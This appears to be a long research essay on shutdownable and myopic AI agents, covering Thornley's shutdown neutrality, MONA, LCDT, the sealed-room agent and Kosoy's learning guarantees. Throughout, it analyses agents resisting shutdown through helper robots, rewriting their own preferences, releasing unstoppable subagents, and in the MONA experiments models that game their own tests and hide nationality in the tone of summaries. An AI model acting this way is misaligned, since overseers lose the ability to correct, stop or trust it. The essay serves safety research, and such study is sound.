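Thornley adapts an example from Soares and colleagues in which a money-making agent is waiting for a coin toss. After bad news, it will earn $2 in total and shut down late. After good news, it has an 80% chance of shutting down early with $2 and a 20% chance of shutting down late with $5. Before the toss, it can build a robot that resists shutdown on its behalf if the news is good, which cuts the chance of early shutdown from 80% to 20%.

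Without the robot, a late shutdown follows bad news with probability 0.5 and good news with probability 0.1, so the agent averages $2.50 when shutdown comes late. With the robot, the probability for good news rises to 0.4 and the average rises to $3.33.

| Option | Expected money if shutdown is early | Expected money if shutdown is late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No robot | $2.00 | $2.50 | $4.50 |
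| Free robot | $2.00 | $3.33 | $5.33 |
| Robot costing $1 | $1.00 | $2.33 | $3.33 |

A neutral agent builds the free robot. If it could act only after learning the result of the toss, it would not resist shutdown, because resisting would then have a downside and improve neither case. Neutrality therefore keeps the agent from resisting shutdown after the toss, but not from building a second agent beforehand to resist for it.

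Thornley accepts this and says the same reasoning could lead a neutral agent to modify its own preferences. He expects neither to cause much trouble in practice, mainly because binding oneself takes resources. In the table, a robot is worth building if it costs less than about 42 cents but not if it costs $1, so the protection depends on the price.

He also argues that a neutral agent will choose the method that takes the fewest resources and won't use more to hide it, since discovery would only lead to an earlier shutdown. Operators could then notice the attempt and switch the agent off. This is an advantage over an agent that conceals its plans, although the operators would still have to stop the robot.

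In the mildest form of the problem, an agent commits itself to shutting down after all but the very best news. It gets most of the available gain this way, because the poor outcomes no longer lower its average for long lives. Thornley expects agents to settle for something like this and to have little left to gain from resisting shutdown after the best news.

An agent might also build helpers because they are useful. Thornley replies that the easiest helper to make is an exact copy, which would be neutral too. Making a capable helper that isn't neutral would probably require a new training process, which overseers could watch for. This argument is persuasive for helpers as sophisticated as their maker, but the worker-agent's machine is far simpler. If adding a stop function uses up one unit at the start, leaving it out is better however long the agent itself lives, so neutrality requires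 the agent to leave it out. Thornley does not aim to meet every requirement for corrigibility, and his results concern the shutdown of the original agent.

### What neutrality costs

Hudson argues that the proposal can reduce performance and that it falls short of corrigibility because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were certain.

One of Thornley's own examples illustrates the loss of performance. An agent can work for $1, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance of early shutdown. If it survives, it earns another $100 either way. Working is worth about $100 on average and stealing about $3, but a neutral agent steals, because stealing pays $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley replies that operators can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about theft, but this helps only if they can tolerate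 its early mistakes.

David Thorstad makes a similar criticism in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. In his example, pressing a button extends a two-step game by three steps. An agent trained to choose randomly between game lengths presses it only half the time, no matter how many more coins the longer game offers. Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger who reasons that he will wish he had kept the money whether or not he goes to jail. Responding to an analogous case, Thornley argues that such reasoning is a mistake only for someone who prefers one of the outcomes, and the agent has no preference between lifespans. On this view the agent's choice is consistent, but its users still miss out on the extra coins when it doesn't press the button.

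The criticism about tiny chances applies even when the agent doesn't resist shutdown. Suppose that after a shutdown command, the agent still has a one-in-a-million chance of continuing to run. It can use its last step before the shutdown to hand over its work, which is worth 1 if it stops, or to prepare its next job, which is worth 3 if it keeps running. If it doesn't weight these values by probability, it prepares the next job because 3 is greater than 1. Designers can partly remedy this in Thornley's framework by scaling the utilities so that the agent acts as if long lives were unlikely. But training fixes those scales, so a command that arrives later doesn't change them.

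### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a training method for POST and tried it on simple agents in gridworlds. The agent repeats the same task many times without remembering which lengths it chose before. For collecting a coin of value c on attempt i, it receives

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

Here λ is between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a history of this length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that chose "long" on its first two attempts gets 0.9c/m for choosing it again and about 1.11c/m for switching. Because the agent can't remember its choices, its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much as it can within that length.

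Cullen and colleagues extended this to neural networks, using 976 boards for training and 200 for testing, each no larger than five by five cells. The agents could move in four directions, collect coins and step on a button that delayed shutdown. On a randomness scale where 1 means an even split between two lengths, agents trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 on the test boards, and ordinary agents scored 0. The agents trained with the new reward also collected about 74% of the coins available for the length they had chosen, against 64% to 67% for ordinary agents. This coin percentage leaves out the loss that Thorstad describes. If a board has a coin worth 2 within reach and one worth 4 that requires the button, an agent with perfect scores collects an average value of 3, when it could get 4 by always pressing the button.

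The study also fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 prompts that each offered a better and a worse result for a short and a long history. The speech prompt comes from a separate test of 500 gambles. The training prompts included no gambles.

| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the long history | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
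| Mean probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Prompts on which paying was the likelier choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The drop on unfamiliar gambles is some evidence that training on lifespans leads to neutrality, as Thornley predicted. The drop is far from complete, since a neutral agent would never pay and these models still gave paying a probability of 0.2 to 0.3. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown when doing so would have improved its score given every length, so it may have learned a simpler rule against delaying shutdown. In an earlier version with a smaller model, training cut the rate at which the model influenced a human overseer from 91% to 47%.

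None of these agents could change itself, bind its later choices or create another agent. The gridworld agents had four moves, and the language models picked from two or four listed options. The closest available action was to start "a process that alters the shutdown probabilities", which took effect regardless of what the agent later learned. To test the incentive in the coin example, an experiment would have to offer the agent a commitment that has little downside and depends on what it learns later.

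## Does a short-sighted agent stay short-sighted?

Myopia keeps the worker-agent from building its machine, and it should discourage other dangerous plans. Gathering power, deceiving an overseer and resisting shutdown tend to lower an agent's reward now and raise it later, so an agent that ignores later reward has no reason to do them. *Open Problems in Myopia*, a forum post by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, gives the example of an agent that only tries to imitate a human. If it ignores the future, it will never imitate badly now to make later imitation easier.

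This reasoning applies to an agent that does not change. Whether a myopic agent would keep itself myopic, or build only myopic successors, depends on which part of the future it ignores.

| Kind of myopia | Days that count on day 1 | On day 2 | On day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current step only (γ = 0) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Current episode only, with two-day episodes | 1 and 2 | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| Moving window of two days | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 |

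An episode and a moving window can cover the same number of days, but only the moving window gives the agent a reason to rewrite itself.

### A long-term planner for an extra 0.1

Suppose an agent with γ = 0 can do today's job itself for a reward of 1.0. It can also start a second agent that does the job slightly better, for a reward of 1.1, and that plans decades ahead. The value of starting the planner is

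Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · (expected value of the next state) = 1.1 + 0 = 1.1

so the agent starts it. What the planner does later affects only the second term, which is zero whether the planner goes on to cure diseases or to seize the power grid. The worker-agent's machine was different because building it earned nothing on the day itself. If someone had paid the agent 1.1 units to build the machine, the most short-sighted version would have built it.

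The agent is just as indifferent to its own future behavior. If raising its own γ from 0 to 0.99 saves a little work today, it will do so, and from tomorrow it will be a long-term planner. The theorem that realistic agents keep their goals doesn't rule this out, because its proof relies on the agent losing expected value when its successor acts badly, and an agent with γ = 0 loses none.

Defenders of myopia can reply that indifference is already a big improvement. A far-sighted agent has a motive to protect its goal from correction, and Hudson sets γ to 0 in the corrigibility transformation partly to remove that motive. A myopic agent also doesn't search for ways to create planners. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that harmful long-term strategies are much less dangerous if an agent can only find them by accident.

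That argument is strong if an action's immediate reward has little to do with its long-term effects. When the action is creating an agent, the two are probably correlated, since a capable helper is useful both immediately and later. A myopic agent also has no reason to shut the helper down afterwards. If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaving a long-term planner running, the chance of at least one such planner after 10,000 steps is about 63%.

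Indifference to later rewards is enough to stop an agent from creating or changing agents if every such action gives less immediate reward than some harmless alternative. The two rewards can also be equal, provided the agent breaks ties in favour of the harmless action. A designer could arrange this with a penalty. If rewards run from 0 to 1, a penalty slightly above 1 for creating an agent outweighs any immediate reward, and the agent ignores later ones.

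The fee still requires someone to recognise the actions that create agents. It also has to be much larger if the designers put long-term predictions into the immediate reward, as Hudson does.

### A window that moves

An agent with a moving window has preferences about what its successor does next. Suppose it counts only the reward from the current step and the one after. At step 2, it will have to choose between X, which gives a reward of 1 immediately, and Y, which gives a reward of 5 one step later.

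| Option at step 2 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Value as seen from step 1 | Value as seen from step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

At step 1, the agent prefers X because step 3 lies outside its window. At step 2, the window includes step 3, so the agent picks Y. An agent that foresees this at step 1 would give up anything less than 1 unit to bind its successor to X. If this uses up 0.5 units, the agent ends with a total of 0.5 instead of 5.

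In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) call a discounting method *time-inconsistent* if the plans that maximise expected discounted utility change over time. They build on Robert Strotz's result that, among discount functions that depend only on how far away a reward is, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Geometric discounting multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor γ for each step of delay.

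The example shows why a constant γ avoids the conflict. From step 1, X is worth γ and Y is worth 5γ². From step 2, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 5γ. Both comparisons favour Y exactly when γ is above one fifth, because moving from step 2 back to step 1 multiplies both values by γ. With a two-step window, the agent gives step 3 no weight at step 1 and full weight at step 2, so it prefers X at step 1 and Y at step 2. Lattimore and Hutter also show that nearly consistent discounting leads to little regret over later changes of plan, which suggests that such an agent would gain little by binding itself.

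Episodes avoid the conflict in another way. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts a sliding horizon of fixed size, which is time-inconsistent, with a fixed finite lifetime, which is time-consistent. An episode works like a short lifetime. On both days of a two-day episode, the agent cares about what happens until the same end date, so its preferences on the first day don't conflict with its preferences on the second.

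Economists have long studied people whose preferences shift like this. *Me, myself and I* (2020), a paper on the mathematics of such problems, distinguishes three types of agent. A *pre-committed* agent sticks to its first plan, so it picks X. A *naive* agent plans to pick X but unexpectedly changes its mind and picks Y. A *sophisticated* agent expects the change and plans around it.

A sophisticated agent with a fixed action set can only plan around the change in its discounting. If it can also rewrite itself, it can turn itself into a pre-committed agent. This is why Hibbard's proof that an agent does not modify itself needed a constant discount factor.

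Binding the successor to X also doesn't constrain what it does from step 3 onwards, and the step-1 agent gives no weight to those later steps. The easiest way to secure X might be to hand control to a program that always picks X at step 2 and then plans a century ahead.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward and used a physical barrier to isolate that episode from the outside world. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by printing text on a screen, and the operator enters replies and rewards between 0 and 1. The operator can leave by pressing a button, but this ends the episode before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn a reward of 0.

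The agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. By the time the operator leaves, the episode's rewards are final, so power over the outside world can't increase them. To stop information from escaping earlier, Cohen and colleagues propose a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with near-vacuums between the layers and a Faraday cage around them. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the computer's memory is erased and the set-up explodes.

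The room alone doesn't guarantee that the agent has no use for outside power. The agent might consider tricking the operator into starting an outside process that later tampers with the memory cell where the computer stores the reward. If the agent believed its true reward was whatever that cell ended up holding, outside power would be valuable again. The agent's experience can't rule out this belief if nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

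Cohen and colleagues therefore bias the agent towards simpler models of the world. It gives each model a starting weight proportional to β to the power ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1 and ℓ is the number of memory cells the model uses to predict events during an episode. At β = 0.01, three extra cells make a model's starting weight a million times smaller. A model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world has to keep track of that world during the episode. Other models can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, which should take less memory.

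The safety theorem concerns *benign* models, in which the current episode's rewards don't depend on outside events caused by that episode's actions. The probability that the agent eventually uses only benign models approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The theorem doesn't bound how long this takes. It assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world.

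Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for the memory assumption is preliminary. They compared the sizes of neural networks that people had used in ten standard test environments, and larger environments tended to need larger networks. But the networks for two environments with the same 24-dimensional state were 400 and 1,600 units wide. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over. The agent needs far more computation than any computer can provide.

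### An agent left running outside

The agent's actions in the sealed room are strings of text, which can be programs. Suppose the operator asks for software to manage a hospital's supplies. The agent can offer a simple program for a reward of 0.90, or a long-term planner that looks better and would earn 0.95. It offers the planner because the reward is higher, and the operator takes it outside and runs it. The theorem still holds, because the agent had no incentive to influence the outside world.

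The theorem can hold even if the planner later interferes with the room. Suppose it bribes the operator before the next episode. The rewards in that episode then depend on an outside event, but one caused by an action in the earlier episode. The definition of a benign model excludes only the effects of the current episode's actions, so an accurate model of the bribe can still be benign. But altering the computer itself would break the theorem's assumption that nobody has tampered with the machine.

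Cohen and colleagues consider one case in which the agent's indifference could be harmful. The agent might threaten to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. They reply that the operator could prevent the damage by doing nothing once outside. This is a good answer to threats, which work only if the operator knows about them, but it doesn't help with a program whose dangers the operator hasn't noticed. They also regard deceptive answers as safe enough to fix by trial and error, which seems wrong if the answer is a capable agent that the operator then runs.

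### MONA

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method from Google DeepMind. It is meant to produce useful long-term behaviour without giving the agent a reason to pursue long-term schemes of its own. The agent learns to maximise only the reward for its current step, but an overseer adds a score for how useful the action looks for the future:

reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

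The overseer must base the approval on a judgement of the action, not on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA agent then has no incentive to control later states or rewards, while an ordinarily trained agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent still has an incentive to influence the approval for its current step, for instance by misleading the overseer.

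Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments where an agent can cheat by coordinating its actions over several steps. In each, they compared the method with ordinary training on the same rewards.

- *Writing tests and code.* A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The experimenters had 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made bad code look good. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent ones.
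- *Loan applications.* The same model summarised an application and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. Cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time, but a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, and its decisions got much worse when the experimenters swapped the nationalities. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.
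- *Boxes and a camera.* An agent on a small board earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. With a long enough planning horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both boxes in. The MONA agent pushed in only one.

The ordinary agents cheated by using one step to help the next, so in effect each agent was cooperating with its own successor. MONA removes the agent's reason to cooperate this way, but it also removes any reason to care whether the successor is safe, except where the overseer's approval provides one.

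None of the three environments included an action for creating or altering another agent. The code-writing model came closest to having one, because a program can start other programs. But its code ran in a sandbox, on the last step of the episode, and the experimenters weren't testing for this.

In another experiment, which did involve a second agent, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval for a loan summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The trained agent couldn't benefit from cooperating with its future self, but it learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. Being short-sighted didn't stop it from influencing another agent when the result counted towards its current reward.

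Starting a subagent could turn a scheme that takes many steps into a single step. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't prevent cheating within one step, so each step must be too small to do unacceptable harm. But a short command can launch a program that runs for a long time. They also allow the overseer to take a long time over an approval, even commissioning a research project. A program launched in the current step could influence the people doing that research before they give their score. Hudson's design prevents this by giving the reward before the agent carries out the action.

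The quality of the approval matters more than the agent's short-sightedness. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-term value of the next state under an optimal policy, the MONA agent behaves like a far-sighted one. An overseer who scored the worker-agent this way would give it 0 + 10 for building the machine on day 1 and 1 + 8 for working, so the agent would build. If the overseer saw no good reason for a machine without an off-switch, they could give building no approval, and the agent would work. MONA therefore helps with subagents to the extent that the overseer can judge them in advance.

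Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version of MONA with a longer planning horizon. This horizon is a moving window, so it can give the agent a reason to bind its successor. Lengthening it doesn't change behaviour steadily in one direction. In one of their examples, an agent earns 91 when it looks one step ahead and −91 when it looks two steps ahead. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and they warn that a model may still cheat over several steps for reasons it didn't learn from this training.

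### An agent that believes it can't influence others

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, limit which effects an agent considers instead of how far ahead it looks. They wanted a form of myopia that would rule out deception. They cite work by Krueger and colleagues showing that a discount factor of 0 doesn't fully remove long-term incentives.

An LCDT agent has a causal graph of the world, in which arrows run from causes to effects and some points represent agents' decisions. Before it chooses, it cuts the last arrow on every path from its current decision to another agent's decision or to one of its own later decisions. It then fills in each of those decisions with a fixed guess about what that agent will do. An LCDT agent therefore expects no benefit from deceiving anyone, or from asking a person to open a door.

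In Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, the agent has no incentive to modify itself either, because any benefit would have to come through its later decisions. They expect it to do nothing, because that takes the least effort. This is the same kind of indifference as at γ = 0, and it fails in the same way if the modification brings a direct benefit now. The indifference also depends on cutting every path at the first decision. A variant that can still influence one decision along each path modifies itself in every test problem that allows self-modification, except the simplest.

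How an LCDT agent handles subagents depends on what its graph labels as an agent. It can plan any distance ahead along a path that contains no other agent's decision. Suppose the worker-agent uses LCDT without discounting. If its graph labels the machine as ordinary equipment, building on day 1 adds 9 units and working adds 1, so it builds. If the graph labels the machine's production as an agent's decision, the worker-agent believes that it can't affect production. It therefore expects building to waste a day, so it works.

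Shimi and Hubinger acknowledge that their guarantees no longer hold if the labels are wrong, for example if the graph represents a human as a set of parts, none of which is an agent. The designer again needs a way to tell agents from other objects, as with Armstrong's robot and boulder.

An LCDT agent can still cause problems when the labels are correct. A commenter pointed out that the agent believes it can't change which of two buttons a person presses, but it can still rewire the buttons. For the same reason, it wouldn't give orders to an existing subagent, but it might give the subagent more powerful tools if it already expected the subagent to use them well. Shimi and Hubinger describe a similar case in which the agent might start building a paperclip factory because it expects its later self to continue the work.

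The same commenter doubted that the agent's beliefs make sense when an action changes what others are *able* to do. An LCDT agent that burns someone's kite must believe the person is still as likely to fly it. It might also delete itself to free up disk space, since it assumes its future self will act the same way regardless. By this logic, the agent would have to believe that a subagent will make the same decisions whether or not the agent builds it.

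Hubinger accepted that the agent's beliefs are incoherent when it decides. He argued that this does little harm in the intended use, where the agent only simulates an idealised group of humans who consult one another. The commenter found that use more plausible, but still didn't see how to stop the agent from creating components that are agents themselves. Since an LCDT agent believes it can't influence what such components decide, it has no reason to make them safe.

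## What do learning guarantees assume about the action set?

Most of the agents discussed so far know in advance what their actions do. A learning agent has to find out by acting. The usual guarantee for such an agent is a limit on its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the true environment from the start. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines regret as

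Reg(γ) = EU∗(γ) − EUπ(γ)

EU∗ is the highest expected utility that any policy over A can achieve in the true environment, and EUπ is the expected utility of the learner π there. Both are weighted averages of reward between 0 and 1. If regret approaches 0 as γ approaches 1, the loss from the agent's mistakes while learning becomes negligible over its long future.

In this formula, π is the whole learning procedure, which maps every possible history to a next action. The proof calculates EUπ by assuming that π chooses the action at every step. If an action at step 3 overwrites the learner's program, something else chooses from step 4 on, and the theorem no longer describes the program that is running. A modeller can correct the formula by adding an "overwritten" state in which π's choices have no effect, but most regret bounds exclude environments that contain such a state.

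### Three commands

Suppose a program issues one of three commands each day for 1,000 days. Command a earns a reward of 0.5, b earns 0.8 and c earns nothing. The program doesn't know the rewards in advance, so it tries each command once, in that order, and then repeats the best one. A standard learner has to try every command at least once, because an untried command might be the best.

| What command c does | Reward over 1,000 days | Regret over 1,000 days | Regret over 10,000 days |
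|---|---|---|---|
| Earns nothing that day | 798.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replaces the learner with a program that earns nothing | 1.3 | 798.7 | 7,998.7 |

The learner behaves the same way in both cases up to day 3. Exploring less often only delays the problem. A learner that picks a random command on 1% of days has about a 96% chance of issuing c within 1,000 days.

Kosoy calls a state a *trap* if reaching it forces regret to grow in proportion to time. In her example, action a earns 1 forever in one environment, while b leads to a state that earns 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two actions. An algorithm can't do well in both, because it has no evidence before its first move and can't recover afterwards.

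Releasing a subagent leaves the learner in place, but it can be just as irreversible. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research programme, says traps are an especially acute problem when there are other agents, because other agents have memory. A subagent that the learner can't stop or reset is another such agent.

Releasing the subagent is a trap if the subagent permanently lowers the reward the learner can get. If the subagent raises that reward, the best policy releases it, and a learner that never does so has high regret. The worker-agent's machine raises the reward, so a good regret bound would mean that the agent learns to build it.

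### How most bounds avoid traps

Learning guarantees commonly assume that the environment has no traps, for example because the learner can get from any state to any other. This excludes environments where the learner can be overwritten, since an overwritten learner can't choose the actions that would lead back to its earlier states.

The other approach divides time into episodes. Some episodic theorems assume that the environment resets after each episode, but a reset wouldn't help an overwritten learner unless it also restored the learner's program. Other theorems measure each episode's regret from the state in which the previous episode ended. If each day in the example is an episode, the best policy from day 4 onwards also starts in the overwritten state and earns nothing. The total regret is therefore 1.1, the same as if c were harmless, although the learner has lost almost 800 units.

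Some traps are hard to enter by accident. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a game in which an agent types bits into a terminal and can find a password only by trial and error. If overwriting the learner required an exact 40-bit string, a learner typing at random would need about a trillion attempts. But a learner that can program could write the string on purpose.

### Asking an adviser

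Kosoy's remedy is to let the agent ask for help. In *delegative reinforcement learning*, the agent can either act itself or pass the choice to an adviser, such as a human operator. It then sees what the adviser did and what happened. The agent starts with N hypotheses, each of which describes both how the environment responds and how the adviser behaves. Every hypothesis must describe an adviser who is *ε-sane*, which means that in every state:

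- the adviser never takes an action that gives up long-run value, and so never enters a trap;
- the adviser takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above ε.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* explains that Kosoy's related earlier work required more of the adviser, who had to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action.

The algorithm works as follows:

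1. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, according to its current probabilities, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a set number of steps.
2. Before each action, it checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If any of them implies that the adviser would never take this action here, the agent delegates.
3. It updates the probabilities after every step and discards any hypothesis that has become too unlikely.

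Suppose the agent in the example knows that a is safe and earns 0.5. It also knows that one of b and c earns 0.8 and the other overwrites it. The adviser issues the good command one day in five and a on the other days. For both b and c, one of the agent's hypotheses implies that the adviser would never issue that command, so the agent delegates instead of trying either. Once the adviser issues b, the agent knows that b is safe and issues it every day. On average, the adviser issues a four times before this happens, so the expected regret is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. The adviser working alone for 1,000 days would have a regret of about 240.

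Kosoy proves that, for γ close enough to 1, the regret is at most

C · [N⁶ · ln N · (1/ε + |A|) · (t + 1)]^¼ · (1 − γ)^¼

where C is a constant, |A| is the number of actions and t measures how much a non-fatal mistake can cost. The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^−¼. If the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), becomes 16 times longer, the bound on regret halves and the number of delegations about doubles. The adviser's share of the decisions therefore falls to about an eighth.

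The factor N⁶ makes the bound weak for an agent with many possible actions. With ten unfamiliar commands, each of which might or might not overwrite the learner, there are N = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 hypotheses, and N⁶ is about 10¹⁸. If C is 1, the bound is uninformative for horizons shorter than 10¹⁸ steps. Kosoy expects that bounds in terms of the number of states and actions are possible, but leaves them for later work. The theorem also requires that the number of states is finite, that one of the N hypotheses is true, and that the designer fixes γ in advance.

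### Does the adviser restore the bound?

*New paper* (2019), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Kosoy's result, says that the protection from traps also covers harmful self-modifications. It adds that, under certain assumptions, the method prevents tampering with the agent's reward or advice channel. Kosoy's paper has no separate theorem about self-modification, but the first claim follows if the modeller represents harmful self-modifications as traps and the adviser always avoids them.

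Requiring that the adviser never take a dangerous action is demanding when the actions are keystrokes. The adviser has to be sane in every state, including one where a dangerous program is one keystroke from completion. The probability of a dangerous action must also be exactly zero, because the algorithm checks only whether the adviser *might* take an action, not how often. If a tired operator would issue the overwriting command one time in a million, an accurate hypothesis about the operator gives that command a positive probability. The command can then pass the safety check, and the agent may issue it without asking.

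The definition of sanity can require an adviser to build a profitable subagent. This follows from Kosoy's definitions, though the example here is not hers. Suppose the worker-agent's machine can run forever, and someone will stop the agent for good at the end of day 2. If the machine hasn't been built by then, the reward is zero from day 3 onwards, so working on day 2 instead of building leads into a trap. A sane adviser therefore has to build the unstoppable machine. An operator who refuses violates both conditions, and the theorem no longer applies.

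The designer could instead assign zero reward forever to any state that contains an uncontrolled subagent. Building one would then be the trap, so it would be sane to refuse. But the state description would have to record whether such a subagent exists, which again requires someone to distinguish Armstrong's hardwired robot from his rolling boulder. The adviser can therefore restore the bound for overwrites that lower the reward, if they recognise every one. For subagents that raise the reward, the designer has to change the reward before the adviser can restore the bound.

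*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also considers agents that start with actions known to be safe and use them to discover others. The theorem compares such an agent only with the best policy that uses discoverable safe actions, so the agent doesn't have to risk an unknown command to meet the guarantee. The overview warns that with a rich set of hypotheses, an agent can at best establish approximately that a new action is safe.

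### Newer bounds

Work in the agenda since 2025 has mostly relaxed a different assumption, that one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, which is implausible if the world contains other agents as complex as the learner. In April 2025, Kosoy announced a paper on *infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory*, in which a hypothesis can leave some of the world's behaviour unspecified. According to the abstract Kosoy posted, each model assigns every decision a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one.

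This is useful for an agent that can't predict exactly what a subagent will do. However, the paper generalises a theory of regret in episodic learning, so it doesn't remove the problem of traps. In another recent paper, on "ambiguous online learning", a learner can give several answers at once, and follow-up work from April 2026 is about predicting sequences. A learner that only predicts has no action that would let it overwrite itself.

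### Learners that edit how they learn

Deliberate self-modification that looks like an improvement can also undermine learning. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study this outside Kosoy's agenda, using the *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. Given enough examples, a PAC learner will probably find a rule nearly as accurate as the best in its class, whatever distribution the examples come from.

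The number of examples a learner needs depends on the *VC dimension* of its class of rules, which is the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible combination. For instance, a rule might label points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. Polynomials of degree up to 9 can fit any labelling of ten points, so fitting ten examples perfectly gives no evidence about the eleventh. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves the fit may never have enough data.

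Wang and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds under self-modification if and only if the union of all the classes the agent might reach has a finite VC dimension. Limiting each class separately isn't enough. A class with only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that can move freely among such classes can reach every rule.

One proposal requires each edit to pass two checks. The edit must reduce the error on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new class of rules must lie inside a limited family fixed beforehand. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ. If the error starts at 0.30, the lowest possible error is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most ten edits.

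This guarantee holds only if the agent can't change the checks or if every change to them preserves the limit. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that whatever protects the checks needs protection too, and they don't claim to have fully solved this regress. The simplest solution lets the agent rewrite anything except the checks, which is still a fixed action set on a smaller scale. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the result to human correction. An agent could keep performing well in the short term while changing itself so that it no longer generalises from a limited number of corrections.

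The theorem covers only prediction from independent examples. An edit could pass both checks and still start a subagent, because neither check tests for that. If the VC dimension is infinite, no guarantee covers every possible distribution, but learning may still succeed on a particular task.

### Running programs to find out what they do

Kosoy's own account of self-improvement concerns *metacognitive agents*, which can act on the outside world and also run arbitrary programs internally and observe their outputs. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suggests that such an agent could use what it learns about computations this way to improve its own learning algorithm. An agent that learns what a program does by running it doesn't need the general proof that the Löbian obstacle blocks.

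The proposal assumes that running most programs has no harmful, irreversible side effects. Kosoy notes that this probably isn't true of all programs, since one might exploit a flaw in the hardware. As a safeguard, she suggests partly randomising the exact code the agent runs. She also warns that an agent certain that its internal computations have no side effects might simulate a malign agent that then escapes. The assumption is therefore least reliable when the program being tested is a capable successor.

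### Which computations is the world running?

A more radical approach puts the agent inside the world it learns about. Ordinary learning agents state their hypotheses in terms of their own actions and observations. Kosoy objects that science doesn't work like this, because physics describes particles or fields, not the colours at each point on somebody's retina. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel instead use hypotheses that jointly describe physical states and the results of computations.

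An operation called the *bridge transform* then determines which computations the physical world is running. Roughly, the world is running a program if it would have been different had the program's result been different. A computer displaying the thousandth digit of π meets this condition for a program that calculates that digit, but an ordinary rock does not. The agent's own program is also a computation, so the agent can find itself in the world by determining where that program is running.

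With ordinary probabilities, the method fails because it implies that nearly every program is always running. *Infra-Bayesian* hypotheses avoid this by using sets of probability distributions, which can leave the probability of a program's result unspecified. The agent then plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows.

Kosoy and Appel define this decision theory and prove results about it, but they don't prove a regret bound. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still includes the goal of finding a physicalist set of hypotheses with efficient learning and a good regret bound. It also says that the theory has no general rule for updating beliefs and may not allow an ideal agent to be defined.

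The original theory also has a drawback, the *monotonicity principle*, which Kosoy calls "bizarre". Under this principle, an agent can value the running of a computation but can't count it as bad in itself. She has since added a note that there is a "seemingly satisfactory solution", and a follow-up on non-monotonic physicalism appeared in April 2025.

Kosoy's overview barely discusses successors. It mentions "descendants of the AI" only to note that an AI meant to learn a user's values shouldn't learn them from its own descendants by mistake. The theory's assumptions still imply some answers about successors, but the derivation below is not Kosoy's own view.

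A physicalist agent can represent the possibility that command c stops its program and starts another one. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the modeller has to add a special state for this. But the agent can represent this possibility without knowing which command is dangerous. If b is dangerous under one hypothesis and c under another, and the agent has no evidence or adviser, it is in the same position as in Kosoy's two environments.

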